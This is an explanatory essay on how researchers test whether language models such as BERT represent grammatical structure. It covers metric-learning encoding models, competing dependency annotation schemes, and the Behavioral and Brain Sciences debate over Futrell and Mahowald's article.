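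Conversely, if the voxel distinguished the two sentences and the model didn't, the prediction would fail on them, but a test with few such pairs would hardly show it in the overall score. This is why *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (2026) argues that prediction scores are not enough. Probes have a similar problem, since both methods search the hidden states for whatever helps predict a chosen target.

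RSA has no weights to fit, so it can't discard the parts of a hidden state that don't match, and this makes it sensitive to whatever produces the largest distances. If a model encodes the topic with large numbers and the roles with small ones, RSA will mostly compare topics. A low RSA correlation may therefore mean that the structure is missing, or only that it contributes little to the distances. In both methods, the score doesn't identify the property responsible for a match or mismatch.

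### Finding the features behind a distance

Jalouzot, Sobczyk and colleagues (2024), in *Metric-Learning Encoding Models Identify Processing Profiles of Linguistic Features in BERT's Representations*, proposed a method that addresses this question. Researchers list the features on which sentences can differ, such as tense or the number of the subject, and give each feature a weight. In the simplest version, the predicted squared distance between two sentences is the sum of the weights of the features on which they differ:

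predicted distance² = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃ + …

Here d is 1 if the sentences differ on a feature and 0 if they don't. The method finds the non-negative weights that best fit the distances between the hidden states.

The three sentences about the chase show how this works. The two active sentences differ in who chases and in the order of the nouns, so their squared distance should be the sum of those two weights. Suppose a model's squared distances for the three pairs, in the order of the table, are 3, 6 and 5:

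chaser + order = 3

order + voice = 6

chaser + voice = 5

The only solution is a weight of 1 for the chaser, 2 for the order of the nouns and 4 for voice (active or passive). Voice therefore matters most in this model, and who does the chasing matters least. In a reader's similarity judgments, the chaser might have the largest weight. Comparing the weights would then explain why the two systems disagree, whereas RSA would only show that they do.

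Real datasets contain thousands of sentences, and no set of weights fits every pair exactly. Researchers therefore also measure each feature's importance by shuffling its values and checking how much worse the method predicts the distances between new sentences. Including several features at once helps researchers separate a grammatical property from things that vary with it, such as word frequency, whereas a probe for one property can't do this by itself.

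In BERT, whether a sentence was a statement or a question had the largest effect on distances in every layer. The effect of tense peaked at layer 5, and whether the subject was "I" or "he" mattered only from layer 7. Whether a relative clause attached to the subject or the object became about a thousand times more important around layer 5. In an untrained BERT, the importance of the features stayed largely constant across layers. The main features had the same order of importance in all 25 retrained copies.

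*What Makes Two Language Models Think Alike?* (Jalouzot, Pallier and colleagues, 2026) used a later version of the method to compare 43 language models. The predicted distances matched the real ones best in the middle layers, with correlations between 0.5 and 0.7. In many models, relative clause structure was also most important in those layers. Models from the same family or released at about the same time weighted the features most similarly. Whether a model was a transformer or another kind of network made little difference.

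The method finds only the features researchers put on the list, and a large weight doesn't show that the model uses the feature. A property that one small mechanism computes might have little effect on the distances within a whole layer. Jalouzot and colleagues suggest applying the method to brain recordings in future work. For the question Fodor and colleagues raised, the list could include roles, noun order, shared words, sentence length and visual appearance, but these properties would have to vary independently across the sentences, which would need to include passives as well as actives.

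## Whether linguistic theory is the right standard of comparison

Researchers take their standard of comparison from linguistics, both when they probe for a syntax tree and when they list the features that might separate two sentences. A syntax tree is itself a hypothesis about how people structure a sentence, and linguists disagree about which trees are right. When a model's hidden states don't match the tree, the model may lack human grammar, or the tree may describe that grammar incorrectly.

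### One sentence, two trees

The tree used so far for "The keys to the cabinet rust" follows Universal Dependencies, a scheme in which content words head their phrases. "Cabinet" depends on "keys", and "to" depends on "cabinet". A rival scheme, Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies, follows the older view that function words such as prepositions are the heads, so "to" depends on "keys" and "cabinet" depends on "to".

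| | Content words as heads | Function words as heads |
|---|---|---|
| Steps from "keys" to "cabinet" | 1 | 2 |
| Steps from "keys" to "to" | 2 | 1 |
| Links between neighbouring words | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Steps from the root to the deepest word | 3 | 4 |

The choice of head even affects how closely a parse connects words that agree. In "The keys have rusted", "have" agrees with the subject, "keys". If function words are heads, "keys" depends directly on "have", but if content words are heads, both depend on "rusted" and are two steps apart.

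Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues tested both schemes in 2020 with a structural probe in the style of Hewitt and Manning. According to Kulmizev and Nivre's summary in *Schrödinger's Tree* (2021), the choice of scheme made little difference on some treebanks (collections of sentences annotated with trees). On others the probe did clearly better with one scheme, but which one depended on the treebank. The suggested causes include average tree height, the type of probe, how annotators split text into words, and the language's word endings.

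None of these causes has much to do with which words head phrases in people's minds. In the example, the function-word tree has more links between neighbouring words, which probes find easily. But it is also deeper, and Diego-Simón and colleagues found that probes get worse with depth. Either scheme could therefore score higher, depending on the sentences. The two trees are also so closely related that a state containing one contains most of the information needed to work out the other. A higher score therefore shows which tree fits a particular probe better, which is not a reason for a linguist to give up the other tree.

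Linguists may also choose a scheme for practical reasons. Kulmizev and Nivre compare "The dog chased the cat from the room" with its Finnish translation, where the single word "huoneesta" means "from the room". If content words are the heads, the word for "room" depends on the verb in both languages. If function words are the heads, "from" comes between the verb and "room" in English, but the Finnish word still depends directly on the verb. Someone comparing languages might want the first scheme even if the second better described what English speakers know.

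### Structure and the ways of marking it

*Schrödinger's Tree* takes its title from conflicting findings about whether the same models represent syntax. Kulmizev and Nivre think much of the conflict arises because researchers don't consistently distinguish two notions of syntax. One is syntactic structure, the abstract hierarchy that constrains what a sentence means. The other is the set of devices that mark this structure, such as word order, function words and endings, which they call coding properties. English mostly marks the subject by its position, while Finnish marks it with an ending, so Finnish words can appear in almost any order without changing who did what to whom.

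Subject-verb agreement is one coding property, and a modest one in English, where the choice is nearly always between two forms, so guessing scores 50%. In Basque, a verb can agree with several participants at once. A high score on English agreement is evidence about one relation in one language, and showing that a model has learned "syntax" requires much more.

The opposite mistake is to treat insensitivity to word order as insensitivity to structure. Around 2020, several teams shuffled the words in language-understanding tests and found that BERT and similar models did nearly as well as before. Pham and colleagues concluded that the tests don't require syntax, while Sinha and colleagues concluded from similar results that the models don't know syntax. But English speakers can also understand some scrambled sentences. Given "chases the cats the dog", they can tell from the singular verb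 that the dog is doing the chasing.

Kulmizev and Nivre also distinguish whether a model *does* learn some part of syntax, whether it *can*, and whether it *needs* to. In 2016, Linzen and colleagues got poor results from next-word prediction. These answered only the first question, for one network and one training set, because no number of failures could show that such networks are unable to learn agreement. Two years later, Gulordava and colleagues got good results in a similar setting, which showed that such networks can learn it.

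### The exchange over Futrell and Mahowald's article

These confusions appear in a recent debate in the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*. Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald's article, *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models*, argues that models don't replace linguistic theories but can inform them. Linguists, psychologists, philosophers and others wrote commentaries, and Futrell and Mahowald (2026) replied in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*. They base their claim that models represent hierarchical structure more on probes and interventions than on fluent output.

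Bolhuis and colleagues, as quoted in the reply, call language models "useless for linguistics". They describe models as probabilistic systems that need vast amounts of data to analyse "externalized strings of words", and people as having an internal system that recursively builds hierarchical structures of thought.

Futrell and Mahowald answer that every part of this description could be true without the conclusion following. Children also learn from something external, a stream of sound, and nobody infers that they can represent only sounds. Nor is there any conflict between probability and hierarchy. A probabilistic context-free grammar has rules such as "a noun phrase can consist of a noun phrase and a prepositional phrase", each with a probability. The probability of a sentence is then

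P(sentence) = Σ (over its possible trees) Π (over the rules in each tree) P(rule)

This system assigns probabilities to strings by building trees, and it is recursive because its noun phrases can contain other noun phrases. It shows that a probabilistic model can have a grammar of this kind, but experiments are needed to determine whether a given transformer does.

Murphy and colleagues' objection is partly about such experiments. They accept that models capture some statistical regularities, but write that models "do not infer grammar the way humans do" and miss fundamental principles of linguistic structure. They cite their own tests, published in 2025. In one, they asked a model to pretend that "glart" means both a group of alien creatures and the action of pleasing, and then to judge whether "Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts" is grammatical.

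Futrell and Mahowald object that the instructions leave unclear whether the verb takes an object and who its subject would be, so even they, as professional linguists, weren't sure of the answer. They tried the prompt on the latest versions of ChatGPT and Claude and judged both answers excellent. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the answer that Murphy and colleagues had intended and raised the same difficulty about the verb. But Futrell and Mahowald admit that they picked an especially fanciful item, so their reply doesn't address the less fanciful ones. One prompt is also weak evidence, even with two models, and they don't generally recommend the method. Their better point is that judging a sentence on request may draw on a different system from the one that produces ordinary text. This weakens the newer models' success as evidence as much as an earlier model's failure.

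In their reply, Futrell and Mahowald also concede that models' "latent parses can be wrong" and that models' representations don't always generalise as people's seem to. They still refuse to conclude that models have no linguistic structure merely because the structure departs from a particular theory, or because a model doesn't parse every sentence as a person would.

That refusal is reasonable, but if matches count as evidence for structure and mismatches never count against it, no experiment could show the claim to be false. Some results clearly should count against it, such as a "subject" direction that followed the first noun even in sentences where that noun wasn't the subject, or a tree that a probe recovered equally well from an untrained network.

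Part of the disagreement is about what it takes for a grammar to be true of anything. Futrell and Mahowald borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of a real pattern, a description that is justified by what it explains and predicts, even if no single mechanism corresponds to it. Dennett's standard example is belief. Most people believe that the moon isn't made of cheese, although they have never had the thought and probably have no separate state in their heads for it. A grammar could be true of speakers and models in the same way.

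This makes it easier for a model to count as having a grammar, but we learn less about its hidden states from the fact that it has one. On Harding's and Yetman's accounts, a model represents the subject of a sentence only if some internal state carries that information and the model uses it. A real pattern in the model's behaviour requires no such state, so someone can accept that English grammar is such a pattern without accepting that the model uses human-like representations.

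### What a sentence can't mean

Coopmans and Martin, in *Diverging views on the role of structured representations*, think that most tests of models use the wrong part of linguistic theory. A grammar, in their view, explains which meanings go with which forms. Separating grammatical strings from ungrammatical ones is only a small part of that job. They illustrate this with four sentences:

| Sentence | Which comes first | Can "he" be the boy? |
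|---|---|---|
| When the boy finished his essay, he was happy | the boy | Yes |
| When he finished his essay, the boy was happy | he | Yes |
| The boy was happy when he finished his essay | the boy | Yes |
| He was happy when the boy finished his essay | he | No |

Word order can't explain the pattern, since "he" comes first in both the second sentence and the fourth. Many linguists explain it with a relation called c-command. Part A of a tree c-commands part B if the first branching point above A is also above B. In the fourth sentence, "he" is the subject of the whole sentence, so the first branching point above it covers everything else, including "the boy". In the second, "he" is inside the "when" clause, and the first branching point above it covers only that clause. Under a rule known as Principle C, a phrase like "the boy" can't refer to the same person as something that c-commands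 it.

All four strings are grammatical, so the usual minimal-pair test can't show whether a model has learned the rule. Coopmans and Martin suspect that next-word prediction does little to teach a model the rule, because the rule affects meaning and hardly shows in the words. When they asked GPT-4o about the fourth sentence in November 2024, it first gave the right reading but then accepted that "he" could be the boy in a suitable context. Children follow the rule from about age three.

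The suspicion is plausible, but one conversation with a model that is now two years old does little to confirm it, and that conversation again tests answers to questions about language. Text may also contain more evidence than they acknowledge. Stories continue with what "he" did next, and a model that has confused two characters will predict the continuation badly. Researchers could look for the restriction by checking which character the model predicts the next sentence will be about.

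Coopmans and Martin also argue that models fail to distinguish possible human languages from impossible ones, such as a language that puts "no" after the third word of every negative sentence. In a 2003 brain-imaging study by Musso and colleagues, people learned such rules as well as they learned real grammatical ones, but activity in the left inferior frontal gyrus, a language area, rose with accuracy only for the real rules. By contrast, Mitchell and Bowers found in 2020 that an LSTM used largely the same weights for agreement in English and in sentences with partly reversed word order.

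If this held for current models, they would differ from people in how far their representations extend, even if they matched people on English. But the evidence is weak because it comes from an older type of network, and overlapping weights can still do different things. In 2024, Kallini and colleagues (including Futrell and Mahowald) reported that GPT-2 learned English more efficiently than any of their impossible languages. Coopmans and Martin reply that those languages were English with an extra rule, so the model may have favoured the less complex language. A fair comparison would need an impossible language with no more rules than the possible one.

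### Competence and performance

Linguists in Noam Chomsky's tradition distinguish competence, a speaker's idealised knowledge of a grammar, from performance, the speaker's use of that knowledge given limited memory and attention. Their theories describe competence, but the text that models learn from is a record of performance.

Millière discusses an argument by Gabe Dupre that builds on this distinction. If the gap between competence and performance is wide, it would be surprising for a system trained to reproduce performance to acquire human competence. Millière points out that the argument depends on the gap being wide, and many linguists think it is much narrower. The case for a wide gap also rests partly on the claim that nobody could learn a grammar from examples alone, a claim that language models have put in doubt.

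The distinction also affects how researchers interpret mistakes. When a person says "The key to the cabinets rust", linguists attribute the error to processing, not to the person's knowledge of grammar. When a model makes the same error, researchers may conclude that it never learned the rule. Millière calls this double standard "anthropofabulation", the philosopher Cameron Buckner's term for judging nonhuman systems against an inflated picture of human ability.

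Researchers still need evidence before calling a model's mistake a performance error, because otherwise the label could explain away any failure. With people, psychologists can often restore the right answer by removing the distraction or allowing more time. Millière suggests that the nearest equivalent in a model might be a case where several internal mechanisms compete to determine the output. If researchers weakened one of them and the model then produced the correct verb, they would have some reason to call the original mistake a performance error.

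### From a mismatch to "no grammar"

Some failures bear only on one theory's account of a construction, not on the rest of the grammar. Lan, Chemla and Katzir argued in 2024 that models haven't properly learned sentences in which one filler serves two gaps. Futrell disputes that the results are failures, but he also points out that syntactic frameworks disagree about whether such sentences involve only the ordinary link between filler and gap or additional machinery. If they need additional machinery, a model could fail on them and still have learned the ordinary link.

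Other failures come from the training method. In 2018, McCoy and colleagues trained networks to turn statements into questions. For "The keys that have rusted can open the door", the correct, hierarchical rule moves "can" to the front because it is the auxiliary of the main clause. A rule based on word order would move "have", the first auxiliary, and the networks learned a rule of that kind. According to Futrell and Mahowald, Ahuja and colleagues (2025) used the same training data with a more realistic training objective, and their models learned the hierarchical rule.

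A mismatch is more serious when it concerns a fact that every theory has to explain. For example, English speakers don't take "he" to be the boy in "He was happy when the boy finished his essay". C-command is one of several analyses of this observation. Similarly, linguists who disagree about heads agree that "have" is plural in "The keys have rusted" because of "keys". If a model got such facts wrong across many words and constructions, under conditions in which people get them right, it would lack something that people know, whichever theory is right. But this conclusion would cover only that part of the grammar.

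### From a match to "human-like"

A model's representations can match a linguist's tree even if the model has learned little grammar. Kulmizev and Nivre describe a 2021 study in which Sinha and colleagues trained versions of RoBERTa on sentences with shuffled words. A dependency probe still recovered trees from these models with considerable accuracy. Information about which words tend to occur together is evidently enough to recover a good part of a tree.

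Even if a model passes every control and does compute the tree that linguists propose, it is human-like only if people compute that tree too. Linguistic theory may be right about people in a weaker sense. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, use the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between the computational level of explanation, which describes the problem a system solves, and the algorithmic level, which describes the representations and steps it uses. They argue that rules and symbols may describe the problem correctly while the mind solves it approximately, with something closer to a neural network.

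If they are right, a model and a person could both fit the same grammar because both have learned English, yet have little in common in how they represent it internally. The missing evidence is about people, and further comparisons between the model and the grammar can't provide it.

### When a model could change a theory of grammar

A model can most directly challenge a claim that something is necessary for learning a language. Some linguists have held that no learner could acquire a grammar from examples without innate knowledge specific to language, and Millière thinks that models have weakened this strong claim. Testing the weaker claim, that children couldn't learn a grammar this way from the language they hear, requires models trained on about as much language as a child hears. In 2024 he judged the evidence from such models to be tentative. Successes are more informative than failures,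 because a model that learns a rule without seeing or touching anything shows that seeing and touching aren't required, while a model may fail because it lacks something else that children have.

Coopmans and Martin stress that even if a model clearly succeeds without structured representations, this doesn't show that people do without them. The model's success removes one argument for a theory, but there may be others. Millière gives the example of "It's raining". A model trained on English will produce the "it", but linguists also want to know why English requires a subject there, and their theories offer an explanation that connects this requirement to other facts about the language.

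Using a model's mechanism as evidence about the structures people have is harder. How much it should change our minds depends on a ratio:

new odds = old odds × P(model develops it, if people have it) / P(model develops it, if people don't)

Suppose a model would develop some mechanism with probability 0.8 if people have it and 0.6 if they don't. Finding the mechanism in the model then raises the odds that people have it by only a third. If the second probability were 0.1, the odds would rise eightfold.

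Futrell and Mahowald in effect expect a high ratio. They think different systems facing the same hard problem tend to find similar solutions, as some artificial networks and the visual system have done in detecting edges. In his commentary, Philip Resnik is more doubtful, partly because he thinks language breaks down into very different subproblems. He points out that sharks and dolphins both catch prey, but sharks find it by sensing electric fields and dolphins by echolocation. Futrell and Mahowald answer that dolphin scientists would still learn a great deal from studying a shark. They would, but mostly by getting new ideas to test on dolphins.

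Grammatical subjects are a possible case. Futrell describes a 2021 study by Papadimitriou and colleagues, who found that a multilingual model encodes subjecthood by degrees and treats the subjects of passive sentences as less subject-like than those of active ones. A theory in which a noun phrase either is or isn't a subject doesn't allow for such degrees, although some linguists have argued for fuzzy categories since the 1970s. The model might show this pattern only because passive subjects usually name whoever is acted upon. If so, its feature would mix grammar with meaning.

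Psychologists could test whether people show the same pattern, for instance by comparing agreement errors after active and passive subjects matched for plausibility, length and distance from the verb. If speakers treated passive subjects as weaker in several such tests, defenders of the all-or-nothing category would have to explain why. The evidence for revising the theory would then come from how people use language, even though researchers got the idea for the experiment from a model.
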